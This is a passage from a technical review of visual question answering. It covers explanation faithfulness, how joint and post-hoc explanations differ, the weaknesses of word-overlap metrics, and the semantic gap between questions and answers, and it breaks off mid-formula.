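# Faithfulness of step-by-step explanations in visual question answering and the semantic gap between question and answer

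## Visual question answering and how systems explain their answers

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, if a photograph shows an umbrella with its handle in the air and the question is "Is the umbrella upside down?", the system should answer "yes". The same question can call for "no" with a different photograph, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) shows such a pair from a standard dataset. Other questions require the system to count dogs, tell whether it is raining or name what is behind a chair. One use of VQA is helping blind people understand their surroundings.

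A one-word answer does not show how the system arrived at it, and systems are often right for poor reasons. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) reports that on the second version of the main VQA dataset, models that never receive the image still answer 67% of the yes/no questions and 27% of the open ones correctly. Such problems have led to interest in systems that also explain their answers. However, a short justification may skip most of the inferences that separate the content of a question from the content of its answer, which this report calls the semantic gap. A stepwise explanation tries to supply these inferences through an ordered series of statements leading from the question to the answer. An explanation may also convince its readers yet have little to do with what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the process behind the answer.

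The letter I stands for the image, q for the question, a for the answer, e for an explanation and r for a series of steps. p(a|I,q) is the probability that a model assigns to the answer a given the image and the question. For the umbrella, a is "yes" and e might be "because the handle points at the sky". A stepwise version r might be "There is one umbrella. Its canopy rests on the ground. Its handle points up. An umbrella held the right way has its handle below the canopy."

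### From choosing an answer to writing text

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed free-form visual question answering and published about 0.76 million questions on 0.25 million images. People could ask anything, but *VQABQ* (2017) reports that 90% of the answers are single words and 98% have at most three. Most researchers therefore treated the task as classification. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes the usual method, which is to keep the 1,000 most frequent answers (around 3,000 for the second version of the dataset), drop training examples with other answers, and train a network to choose from the list. Such a network can only output an entry from the list, so its builders had to attach a second network to explain its answers in words.

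Later systems used language models to produce their output. In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) joined an image encoder to a small version of the language model GPT-2, which wrote the answer as ordinary text. By 2024, a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, could do the whole task from a prompt. In *Towards Efficient and Robust VQA-NLE Data Generation with Large Vision-Language Models*, Irawan, Winata and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 write the questions, answers and explanations. More recent systems write a chain of thought, a series of steps that comes before the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines systems whose chains contain visual material as well as text. The classifiers and the small models built on GPT-2 have since been replaced, but the order in which a system produces its answer and its explanation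 matters as much as it did then.

### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Older systems choose an answer first and then explain it. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) presents a typical example, called PJ-X. One part of the system picks an answer a from 3,000 candidates, given the image I and the question q, by drawing from p(a|I,q). Another part then writes a justification e by drawing from p(e|I,q,a). This explanation is post-hoc because the answer is fixed before the explanation is written, so the explanation cannot change it. If the answer is wrong, the second part still writes a justification for it.

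Sammani and colleagues object that separate models for answering and explaining are "completely independent", which disconnects the explanation from the reasoning. That seems overstated for PJ-X, whose explaining part reuses the answering part's combined question-and-image features. But the explaining part learns to imitate sentences that people wrote, and nothing in the training rewards it for reporting how those features led to the answer.

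Their own remedy is a joint model. NLX-GPT writes a single string, whose template *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives as "the answer is … because …". The single model also did well: on the VQA-X dataset it reached 83.1% accuracy, against 80.5% for the best earlier system with separate parts. Sammani and colleagues conclude that the explanation is now "intrinsic" and connected to the reasoning behind the answer. The mathematics is less generous. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole string is

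p(a,e|I,q) = p(a|I,q) · p(e|I,q,a),

which is the same product as before. What has changed is that one set of weights computes both factors. That makes a connection between them possible without showing that there is one.

Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023), in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations*, trained one model, UMAE, to answer questions, explain given answers, and do both together. An artificial marker at the start of the input specifies the task. Whitehouse and colleagues expected joint generation to make answers and explanations more consistent. On 770 questions that all the compared models answered correctly, UMAE's explanations scored 46.8 for similarity to human explanations, against 42.4 for a pair of separately trained models. But they write that human judgement would be needed to compare explanations produced jointly with those produced after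 the answer.

In a joint model that answers first, the explanation can affect the answer only through training. In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model called UnifiedQA on school science questions. It scored 70.1% when trained to give only the answer and 74.1% when trained to give the answer followed by a lecture and an explanation. Lu and colleagues call this added text a chain of thought, but the model generates it after the answer, so the gain must come from how training on the text changed the model's weights.

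The steps can influence the answer only if the model generates them first. In that case, the model samples the steps r from p(r|I,q), given the image I and question q, and then samples the answer a from p(a|I,q,r). This order does not guarantee that the steps affect the answer. If p(a|I,q,r) is the same for every r, the steps have no effect, and the explanation is effectively post-hoc even though it precedes the answer. If the steps do affect the answer, a false step can lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been correct.

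An experiment by Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, gives some idea of how much reasoning steps can affect a model's answers. They gave their best model, GPV-2, a human-written rationale with each question, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 53.7% to 67.2%. When they masked the answer wherever it occurred in the rationale, accuracy was 58.3%. About a third of the gain remained, and the rest seems to have come from the model copying the answer from the rationale.

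Lu and colleagues tested the different orders with GPT-3, which received a caption in place of the image. On 1,000 questions, it scored 73.6% with the answer first and between 51.5% and 60.6% with the lecture, the explanation or both first. They attribute the drop mainly to outputs that stopped early or reached the length limit before giving an answer, which is a limitation of a 2022 system, so the result should not be taken as evidence that steps mislead a model. With a current vision-language model, the order depends largely on what the prompt asks for.

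### Four datasets and where their explanations come from

Much of the research on explanation in VQA draws on four datasets, and they differ most in what they supply as an explanation.

Park and colleagues collected VQA-X, which has 28,180 images, 32,886 question-answer pairs and 41,817 explanations averaging under nine words. To avoid questions like what colour a banana is, they chose ones that earlier annotators estimated a person would have to be at least nine years old to answer. They added pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. One question is "Can these people arrest someone?", and the explanation for the answer "yes" is that they are Vancouver police, as a banner on their motorcycles shows. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), the annotators saw the image, the question and the answer, and wrote the clause that would follow "because". The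 human explanations are therefore post-hoc too. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues also complain in *e-ViL* (2021) that many of them could be written from the answer alone, without the image.

Questions in A-OKVQA require more knowledge of the world. The dataset has 24,903 questions on 23,692 images, with three rationales for each question. One rationale, about an old man with a cart, says that people use that type of cart to avoid walking, so the man probably has trouble walking. This rationale supplies a link that is not in the picture. The writers again worked backwards from the answer, since Schwenk and colleagues asked them to explain in one or two simple sentences why a particular answer was correct.

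GQA instead starts from the question. Hudson and Manning generated 22 million questions about 113,000 images by computer, using each image's scene graph, a structured list of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They then cut these down to a balanced set of 1.7 million, in which guessing common answers succeeds less often. Every question comes with a functional program, a chain of simple operations equivalent to it. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program selects the tables, filters for the white one, moves to the apple on it and queries the colour. Because the program lists every condition in the question, researchers can turn it into a step-by-step explanation. The program describes how one could answer the question, and was generated before any model attempted it.

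Lu and colleagues built ScienceQA from school curricula. It has 21,208 multiple-choice questions, of which 90.5% come with an explanation and 83.9% with a general lecture on the topic. In one item, a baby's hand opens a cabinet door, and the pupil has to decide whether the force is a push or a pull. According to the explanation, the hand applies a force to the door, the force opens the door, and its direction is toward the hand, so it is a pull. Of the four datasets, ScienceQA has the human-written text closest to a chain of steps. But only 10,332 of the questions (48.7%) have an image, and most of those images are diagrams, so more than half of an overall ScienceQA score comes from questions that don't test visual question answering.

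### Scoring explanations by word overlap

If a dataset includes human explanations, an easy way to grade a model's explanation is to count how many words it shares with the human one, called the reference. BLEU-4 calculates the fraction of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, and penalizes sentences that are too short. METEOR matches single words, including by stem or synonym, and deducts points for scrambled order. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the collection of references.

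Kayser and colleagues mention a case in which a model is asked what activity a picture shows. It answers "surfing" and explains that a person is riding a surfboard on a wave. That explanation would fit most surfing pictures, but this one shows a dog. The model's false explanation and a true one could each be compared with a human reference such as "a dog is riding a surfboard on a wave".

| Runs shared with the reference | False: "a person is riding a surfboard on a wave" | True: "the dog is standing on a board in the surf" |
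|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Two words | 6 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Three words | 5 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Four words | 4 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.75 | 0 |

The false sentence scores much higher, because it gets only one word wrong and that word counts no more than "a" or "on". CIDEr would probably penalize the missing dog more heavily, and METEOR might match a synonym or two in the true sentence, but both would still reward the shared wording. *Towards Reasoning-Aware Explainable VQA* (Vaideeswaran, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in real output from its own model, where a wrong explanation has a very high overlap score and another explanation, which human annotators accepted as valid, has a poor one.

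Good explanations of the same answer can also differ in content. Kayser and colleagues point out that one can explain why a girl is happy by mentioning either her smile or the goal her team has just scored, and the two sentences may have almost no words in common. They compared automatic scores with human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations. On VQA-X, the rank correlation was 0.37 for BLEU-4, 0.40 for CIDEr and 0.44 for METEOR. On a set of harder questions about film scenes, the correlation for BLEU-4 was only 0.04.

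Word-overlap scores can rank systems in the opposite order from human raters. In the ScienceQA experiments, UnifiedQA had a BLEU-4 of 0.370 and GPT-3 had 0.052, yet human raters found 65.2% of GPT-3's explanations relevant, correct and complete, against 56.9% of UnifiedQA's. UnifiedQA probably scored higher on BLEU-4 because it had learned the wording of the lectures in its training set, where 261 different lectures are shared among nearly 18,000 questions.

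Whitehouse and colleagues note that an explanation of a wrong answer can overlap well with the reference explanation, so they follow Kayser and colleagues in scoring only the explanations that accompany correct answers. This is a reasonable fix, but it excludes the cases in which a user would most want to know what the system was doing.

An overlap score compares the explanation with a reference text and depends on nothing inside the model, so it cannot measure whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose two models answer "surfing" and explain that a dog is riding a surfboard, but one used the dog and the board while the other used the amount of blue water. Their scores are identical, though only the first explanation is faithful. If the second model wrote instead that pictures with this much sea usually go with "surfing", its explanation would be faithful but would score close to zero.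 A better metric of the same type would not help, and neither would human raters who judge only whether the explanation supports the answer, because they too see the text and not the process. Such raters measure something closer to plausibility, which is how well an explanation convinces a reader.

Overlap scores are still widely used. *Multimodal Rationales for Explainable Visual Question Answering*, by Li, Vosselman and Yang, describes BLEU, ROUGE (another overlap score) and CIDEr as the usual measures for explanations in VQA, but criticises them for leaving out the image. Some researchers now measure faithfulness separately. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) measures it for VQA-X, and *WeNLEX* (2026) reports faithfulness and plausibility as distinct results for chest X-rays. Researchers dispute what these separate measures capture. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied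 Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and check an explanation against it.

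## How an explanation of the answer alone loses the question

An explanation can be true and support the answer, yet have little to do with the question. In *An Explainable Vision Question Answer Model via Diffusion Chain-of-Thought*, Lu, Lu and Luo (2024) attribute this to the "semantic distance" between question and answer. They argue that in complex cases the two can be so far apart that an explanation written only for the answer diverges from the content of the question. They propose a model that reasons in steps and explains each one. Their diagnosis seems right, but "distance" could mean several things, and an example would make it easier to choose between them.

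### The wooden tray

Suppose a photograph shows a woman sitting at a table with a cup in front of her, a tray to the left of the cup and an empty chair to the right. Someone asks, "What is the object to the left of the woman's cup made of?" The system answers "wood" and explains, "because it has a visible grain". The answer is correct, and the tray does have a visible grain. But the table and chair are wooden too, so the explanation fits all three objects and doesn't show how the system picked out the tray.

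A fuller path from the question to the answer would be:

1. There is one woman in the picture.
2. The cup in front of her is hers.
3. The object to the left of that cup, as the viewer sees it, is a tray.
4. The tray has a visible grain.
5. A visible grain usually means that an object is made of wood.
6. So the tray is made of wood.

The explanation contains step 4, with "it" in place of the tray, and readers can supply step 5 themselves. It omits steps 1 to 3, although they correspond to most of the words in the question. A GQA-style program for the question would select the woman, move to her cup, move to the object on its left, and query that object's material, but the explanation covers only the query.

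This omission can hide a mistake. If the woman faces the camera, her left is the viewer's right, and a system that took her point of view would pick the chair. It would still answer "wood", with the same explanation. A system that ignored most of the question and described the table would do the same. As Hudson and Manning note, most tables in VQA data are wooden, so that shortcut would often give the right answer. If someone swapped the tray for a plastic one, a system that had found the tray should change its answer, while the other two would still answer "wood". A user can't tell from the original explanation which system they have.

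In conversation, a reply like "wood, you can see the grain" relies on the question to identify the object. This works when the listener can see the picture and has no reason to doubt that the speaker means the same object. With a VQA system, the choice of object is often in doubt, and some users, such as blind people, cannot check it.

Compositional questions like this one, which combine several operations, make up 52% of GQA but 3% of the second version of the main VQA dataset, by Hudson and Manning's count. VQA-X takes its questions from the VQA data, so a system that learns to explain from VQA-X probably gets little practice in stating which object it means.

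### Omissions, restatements and irrelevant facts

An explanation can lose the question by leaving out conditions, restating the answer ("because it is a wooden object"), or mentioning something true but irrelevant to the answer ("because the woman is sitting down"). All three appear in the literature.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to choose what time of day a photo shows. It wrongly answers "noon", and its explanation mentions a clock on a building but omits the time on the clock, which would have determined the answer. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an explanation that gives an irrelevant fact. Asked "Is this room neat?", a model correctly answers "yes" and explains, "There is a toilet and a sink."

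Restatement is harder to catch automatically because a restated answer looks like excellent support. *RORA* (2024) makes this point about the common practice of grading an explanation by how much it helps a second model predict the answer. A bad explanation can score very high simply by repeating the answer. The masking experiment with A-OKVQA suggested that human-written rationales benefit from this too.

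In *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested how much systems use the question when choosing an explanation. They used Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a dataset about film scenes. A model first picks one of four answers to a question. It then receives the question and the right answer and picks one of four rationales. The researchers removed the question from this second task and left everything else unchanged.

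| Model | Correct rationale, with the question | Correct rationale, without it | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 67.2% | 66.3% | 0.9 |
| HGL | 70.6% | 69.8% | 0.8 |
| CCN | 70.5% | 70.4% | 0.1 |

The models beat the 25% expected from guessing, but they hardly needed the question to do it. Li, Guo and colleagues think the models matched words, since the right rationale often repeats words from the right answer. They also found that the models put most of their attention on the answer (a median of 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model) and the rest on the question. The removal test is better evidence, because attention weights do not show what a model relied on. Its weakness is that many VCR answers are whole sentences, and one like "He's about to start singing" gives away most of the question. A one-word answer like "wood" would give away very little. Choosing a rationale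 from a list is also easier than writing one.

### Three faults and a training method for them

Lai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Faithful Natural Language Explanation Using Multi-Level Contrastive Learning in VQA*, sorted the faults of explanations differently. They looked through cases in which NLX-GPT had answered wrongly and named three problems:

- Deductive unsatisfiability: the explanation does not lead to the answer. The model answers that it is summer because people are skiing and snowboarding.
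- Factual inconsistency: the explanation is false of the image. The model answers that the water is calm because there are no waves, when the picture shows otherwise.
- Semantic perturbation insensitivity: a small change to the question or image alters the meaning but not the output. Asked what is above the toilet, and then what is above the mirror, the model both times answers "towels" and explains that they are terry cloth and rectangular.

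These overlap only partly with the ways of losing the question. An irrelevant fact is a case of deductive unsatisfiability. A restatement passes the deductive test, since "it is a wooden object" implies that it is made of wood. The tray explanation passes both the deductive and factual tests. The towel example is closest to the tray example because its explanation describes the towels without mentioning where they hang, so it fits both questions equally well. Still, a model could find the right object every time and leave it out of the explanation, so omission does not prove insensitivity. Factual inconsistency is separate, because an explanation can address every condition in the question and get one of them wrong.

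An earlier list by Kayser and colleagues in *e-ViL* also has no option for an explanation that fails to address the question. Their raters could mark an explanation as insufficient to justify the answer ("because it's cloudy" for a sea that is not calm), as a wrong description of the image, or as nonsense ("a man cannot be a man").

Lai and colleagues built a system called MCLE to reduce the three faults. Like NLX-GPT it uses GPT-2, but it writes the explanation before the answer. The main addition is contrastive training, which teaches a model to give similar internal vectors to things that belong together and dissimilar ones to things that don't. Each comparison has an anchor y, a matching item x and a set S of mismatched items. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

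L = −log [ exp(sim(x,y)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(s,y)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the items s in S, sim is the similarity of two vectors, and τ is a constant (0.2) that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as the anchor moves towards its match and away from the mismatches. MCLE uses three such comparisons, one for each fault.

| Fault | Anchor | Match | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
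| Deductive unsatisfiability | Image, question and explanation | The right answer | Answers to other questions |
| Factual inconsistency | Explanation and answer | The image and question | The same question with other images, taken from examples with a similar question but a different answer |
| Perturbation insensitivity | Explanation and answer | The objects and words that contribute most to the answer | The image and question with those objects and words masked |

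Only the last comparison changes the question, and it seems poorly suited to the tray problem because it selects the words that already contribute most to the model's answer. If a model has learned to ignore "to the left of", those words will contribute little, so the training is unlikely to select them and teach the model to use them.

MCLE did improve on earlier systems. On VQA-X its accuracy was 87.7%, against 85.6% for the best of them, S3C, and its explanations scored 80.8 out of 100 with human raters, against 77.4. On A-OKVQA the accuracy rose from 33.5% to 34.7% and the human score from 54.7 to 57.9. Three raters also recorded which fault they found in each unsatisfactory explanation on VQA-X:

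| Fault | PJ-X | NLX-GPT | S3C | MCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive unsatisfiability | 28.4% | 22.2% | 18.9% | 17.1% |
| Factual inconsistency | 21.1% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| Perturbation insensitivity | 9.2% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |

From PJ-X to MCLE, deductive failures fell by 11.3 percentage points, while insensitivity fell by only 1.4. Insensitivity, the fault closest to losing the question, was the least common from the start, but it also fell the least over five years of better systems. It may be more common than the table shows, because a rater who sees one question at a time can't tell whether the system also gave the towels explanation when asked about the mirror.

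Removing the comparison aimed at insensitivity lowered the human score from 80.8 to 79.2, while removing the one aimed at factual inconsistency lowered it to 77.6. In one example, the model without the insensitivity comparison answers "no" to "Are the trees bare?" and explains that the ground is covered in dirt. The full model explains that the trees are covered in green leaves. This suggests that the comparison can help an explanation stay on the subject, though one example is weak evidence.

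Lai and colleagues present all this as a gain in faithfulness, but their raters judged only whether the explanation was consistent with the answer, so "Because it has a visible grain" would presumably have received full marks.

### When only the wording changes

The towels explanation stays the same when the meaning of the question changes. An explanation can also fail by changing when the meaning stays the same. Yeh and colleagues looked for this by replacing words in questions with near-synonyms.

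The paper's opening example is a picture of a woman skiing downhill in goggles. Asked why she is wearing goggles, the model answers "to protect eyes" and explains that she is wearing them to protect her eyes. This explanation only restates the answer, so it was poor even before the question was changed. When "wearing" is changed to "using", the model answers "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". It seems to have learned an association between "using" and cameras and lost track of the goggles, which the question still mentions.

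Yeh and colleagues tested models based on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, on VQA-X and A-OKVQA. For comparison, they used a cruder change that turns one noun into a plural, as in "Is this rooms clean?" Explanations scored lower with the synonyms than with the plurals, by 4% on BLEU-2 (BLEU with sequences of up to two words) for VQA-X and by 1.9% on METEOR for A-OKVQA. These figures are differences between two kinds of altered question, so they don't measure the full drop from the original wording.

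Word overlap is no more reliable here than in the surfing example. The model gave the toilet-and-sink explanation in this experiment, after "clean" in the question was changed to "neat". The human reference is "Everything is spotless and in its place." When Yeh and colleagues added a sentence of background knowledge to the question, defining cleanliness as the absence of dirt, dust or clutter, the model explained that "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor". This explanation is clearly better, but it shares only one word with the reference ("is"), while the toilet-and-sink explanation shares two ("is" and "and"). A score can also go down just because an explanation follows the question's new wording, which is not a fault.

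The answer was "yes" in both cases, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The added sentence also supplies an inference that the original explanation lacked, about what a room has to be like to count as clean. But Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions with such sentences attached, so the improvement may come partly from the extra training.

Li, Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on VCR, where scoring doesn't depend on word overlap because models choose from a set of options. They reworded the questions, answers and rationales with an online paraphrasing tool. The three models they tested lost between 11.0 and 14.2 percentage points in choosing both answers and rationales. R2C, for example, fell from 63.8% to 52.8% on answers and from 67.2% to 54.7% on rationales. These are large drops, but the tool turned "He's about to start singing" into "He's around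 to begin singing", which is not natural English. Synonym replacement has a milder form of the same problem. For example, Yeh and colleagues changed "Is this at an event?" to "Is this at an invitational?", but not every event is an invitational. Some of the measured inconsistency must come from questions whose meaning changed or that stopped making sense.

Both experiments used small models that are now well out of date, and Yeh and colleagues left larger vision-language models such as LLaVA to future work. The results show that this failure can happen without affecting the answer, but they don't measure how often it happens in current systems.

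### What "distance" could mean

If the problem is a distance between question and answer, that distance should be measurable. Three obvious candidate measures are how much the two texts differ, how many inferences are needed to get from one to the other, and how many of the question's conditions an explanation covers.

Difference between texts is the easiest to compute. A trained network can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With v(q) and v(a) for the embeddings of the question and the answer, one could define the distance as

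d(q,a) = 1 − cos(v(q), v(a)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. This is useful for other purposes. Yeh and colleagues, for instance, used the cosine to discard reworded questions that had strayed too far from the original.

As a measure of the gap it fails on the word "yes". "Yes" is far in wording from almost any question, but the inference may be very short. Here are four questions with the number of operations in a GQA-style program for each:

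| Question | Answer | Wording of the answer | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an apple in the picture? | yes | Unlike the question | 2 |
| Is there an apple on the black table? | yes | Unlike the question | 4 |
| What is the object to the left of the woman's cup made of? | wood | Loosely related | 4 |
| Is the object to the left of the woman's cup wooden or plastic? | wooden | Repeated from the question | 4 |

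Answering the first question only requires searching for an apple and checking that there is one. The last question contains its answer, so the embeddings of the question and answer would be fairly close, but answering it takes as much work as answering the version without options.

Replacing "yes" with the full statement it affirms would not fix the embedding distance between question and answer. He et al. do something similar for their own measure, using a language model to turn each question and answer into a declarative sentence, so that "yes" becomes "There is an apple in the picture." But this sentence is nearly the same as the question, as it would be for any yes/no question, however long the reasoning behind the answer. The distance, which was too large for easy questions, becomes too small for hard ones. In both cases it doesn't depend on the image, even though most of the inferences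 have to be made from it.

Counting inferences captures differences in difficulty that a distance between words could not. Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Explicitly Guided Difficulty-Controllable Visual Question Generation*, define a question's difficulty as the number of reasoning steps needed to answer it. In their example, the answer is always "candy", but the number of steps varies. The shortest question uses one relation (the candy is to the left of a man), and longer versions add more, such as identifying the man through his relation to something else.

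Xie and colleagues checked their definition by running four older VQA models on GQA questions with one or two relations. All four did worse with two, but only by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points. The model with the largest drop went from 43.7% to 41.0%. The number of steps is therefore related to difficulty but explains little of it in this range. Hudson and Manning found a similar trend. The accuracy of their best model fell as the number of operations rose, but it increased with the number of words in the question, so question length is not a good measure of the number of inference steps. They suggest that longer questions may give a model more clues to guess from.

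A count of steps has two weaknesses. It depends on what one counts as a step, so counts can be compared only within one scheme. The tray question has two relations by Xie and colleagues' method, four operations as a program and six sentences in the list above. Steps also differ in difficulty. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) separates the difficulty of finding the evidence in an image from the difficulty of the inference that follows. Reading a tiny clock in the background may be one step and very hard. Working out from someone's posture what they intend to do may also be one step, but it needs knowledge that no relation between objects provides.

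Xie and colleagues left out yes/no questions because their method starts from the answer to find the chain of relations, and "yes" does not point to any object. One can still count the steps for yes/no questions by starting from the question itself, as the GQA programs do.

The number of steps belongs to the question and the image, though, and is the same whatever the explanation contains. To find out how much of the gap an explanation leaves open, one has to look at coverage. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, propose a measure of this kind called Concept Attribution. It starts with the set C(I,Q) of visual concepts in the image I that are relevant to the question Q, and gives the share of them that the explanation E mentions, explicitly or implicitly:

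S(I,Q,E) = Σ M(c,E) / |C(I,Q)|,

where the sum runs over the concepts c in the set and M(c,E) records whether E mentions c. If the relevant concepts for the tray question are the woman, the cup, the tray and the grain, the explanation "because it has a visible grain" mentions one of the four and scores 0.25. One could argue for 0.5 on the grounds that "it" mentions the tray implicitly, which shows how much depends on the judge.

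Hossain and colleagues introduced the measure because others start from the explanation and so cannot detect what it leaves out. One of these is Contrastiveness, the measure for which He and colleagues wrote their declarative sentences. They mask the answer options in the explanation so that restating the answer doesn't count, then use a language model to estimate how strongly the rest of the explanation implies each possible answer. The score is the probability for the model's answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the options. In the clock example, the probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, which gives a score of 0.57. A low score suggests that the explanation lacks something decisive. For the tray, however, the score would be close to 1, because "a visible grain" points to wood rather than plastic, metal or glass. Contrastiveness would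 miss the flaw in the tray explanation because it compares different answers, and the explanation fails to distinguish between objects with the same answer.

Coverage of concepts is not quite enough either. "The woman's cup stands on a tray with a visible grain" wrongly puts the cup on the tray instead of beside it. It still scores 1 because it mentions all four concepts, and a list of concepts leaves out the relation in the question. A better measure counts conditions, including relations, as a functional program does. For the tray, the conditions are that the cup is the woman's and that the object is to the left of the cup, plus the property the person wants to know. The original explanation covers only the property.

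An explanation doesn't always have to cover every part of the question. The answer to "Is there a red apple on the table?" is "yes" only if every condition holds, but one failed condition is enough for a "no", and the explanation doesn't have to mention the others. Hudson and Manning's dataset has long answers that explain a "no" well by naming the failed condition, such as "No, there is an apple, but it is green."

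The "distance" between question and answer is therefore best understood as the set of inferences that lead from the conditions in the question, through the image, to the answer. Counting these inferences gives a rough size for the gap, provided the steps are always divided in the same way. Listing them is more useful, because two explanations can each omit one step and leave quite different things unexplained. Difference in wording is not part of this distance, so a one-word answer such as "yes" is not a sign of a large gap.

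## What it means for an explanation to track the model's reasoning

A model could list every inference between a question and its answer without having used any of them. Coverage cannot detect this because it compares the explanation with the question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and argue that researchers should test it separately from plausibility. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

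### One question and four explanations

Suppose a street photograph shows a red bus parked in front of a bakery. The bakery is open and its door stands wide open, but its lights are off and it has no customers. Someone asks, "Is the shop behind the red bus open?" A model might reply in any of these ways:

| Answer and explanation | What led the model to the answer | Covers the question | True of the image | Right answer | Faithful |
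|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The shop behind the red bus is a bakery. Its door is open, so the shop is open." | It says "yes" whenever someone asks if a shop is open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Yes, because it is daytime." | It associates daylight with open shops | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes. The bakery behind the red bus has its lights on." | It mistook a reflection in the bakery's window for a lamp | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
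| "No. The bakery behind the red bus has no customers, so it is closed." | It found the bakery and drew a poor inference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a model is asked whether a bakery is open, and it answers "yes" and explains step by step that the door is open. The explanation would convince almost anyone, and it covers the whole question. But it played no part in producing the answer, and the model would have said "yes" even if the bakery were boarded up. Readers can't tell this from the text and would have to show the model a closed bakery to find out.

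"Because it is daytime" would persuade few people, but it lets the user see that the model never looked for the shop. The explanation about the lights is wrong about the picture, but it shows the mistake the model actually made. The one about customers leads to a wrong answer and shows where the reasoning went wrong.

Real systems can also have some of these properties without the others. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained vision-language models to write a rationale and then judge whether an image would persuade people of a message. The training made the rationales truer of the images and more consistent with the models' decisions, but there was a trade-off with sensitivity, which is whether a decision responds to changes in the visual evidence that the rationale cites. The open-door explanation would likewise be true and consistent but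 fail on sensitivity. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, similarly argue that in models that plan a car's path, agreement between reasoning and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### Testing faithfulness without human judges

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. They also want tests that work without human-provided correct answers, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. VQA studies commonly score explanations only when the model's answer is correct, which is therefore unsuitable for testing faithfulness.

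An explanation that helps people may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's decision, but picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* accordingly treats utility, or how far an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

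Researchers therefore have to infer the reasoning from how the model behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

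All of these assumptions are easy to doubt. Two people can get the same sums by different methods, and the bus in the bakery question matters only in combination with the word "behind". The assumption about parts of the input is still useful because it supports a test called erasure, in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as important and check whether the answer changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which an explanation misrepresents the model, because every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

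### Two routes from the image to the answer

When a model writes its steps before its answer, the image and question can influence the answer in two ways. They can shape the steps, which then shape the answer. They can also influence the answer directly, because the model still has access to them when it produces the answer.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name the four possible patterns for text-only models. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the steps. With a common cause, the instruction produces both the steps and the answer, but the steps do not affect the answer. The open-door explanation fits this pattern. In a full connection, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the steps. In isolation, it affects the answer by neither route.

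They tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, by putting errors into its steps. In a separate test, they kept the steps fixed and added a hint at a wrong answer to the instruction. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Task | No change | Errors in the steps | Misleading hint, same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding long numbers | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% |
| School maths word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% |

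The same model's behavior was therefore close to a common-cause structure on one task and to a causal chain on the other. On the word problems, it may have copied the last number in the altered steps, which would count as a causal chain but require little reasoning.

To define the two effects for VQA, let I′ be a copy of the image with the relevant object edited, r′ the steps that the model writes for I′, and a′ the answer that I′ calls for. The effect through the steps is

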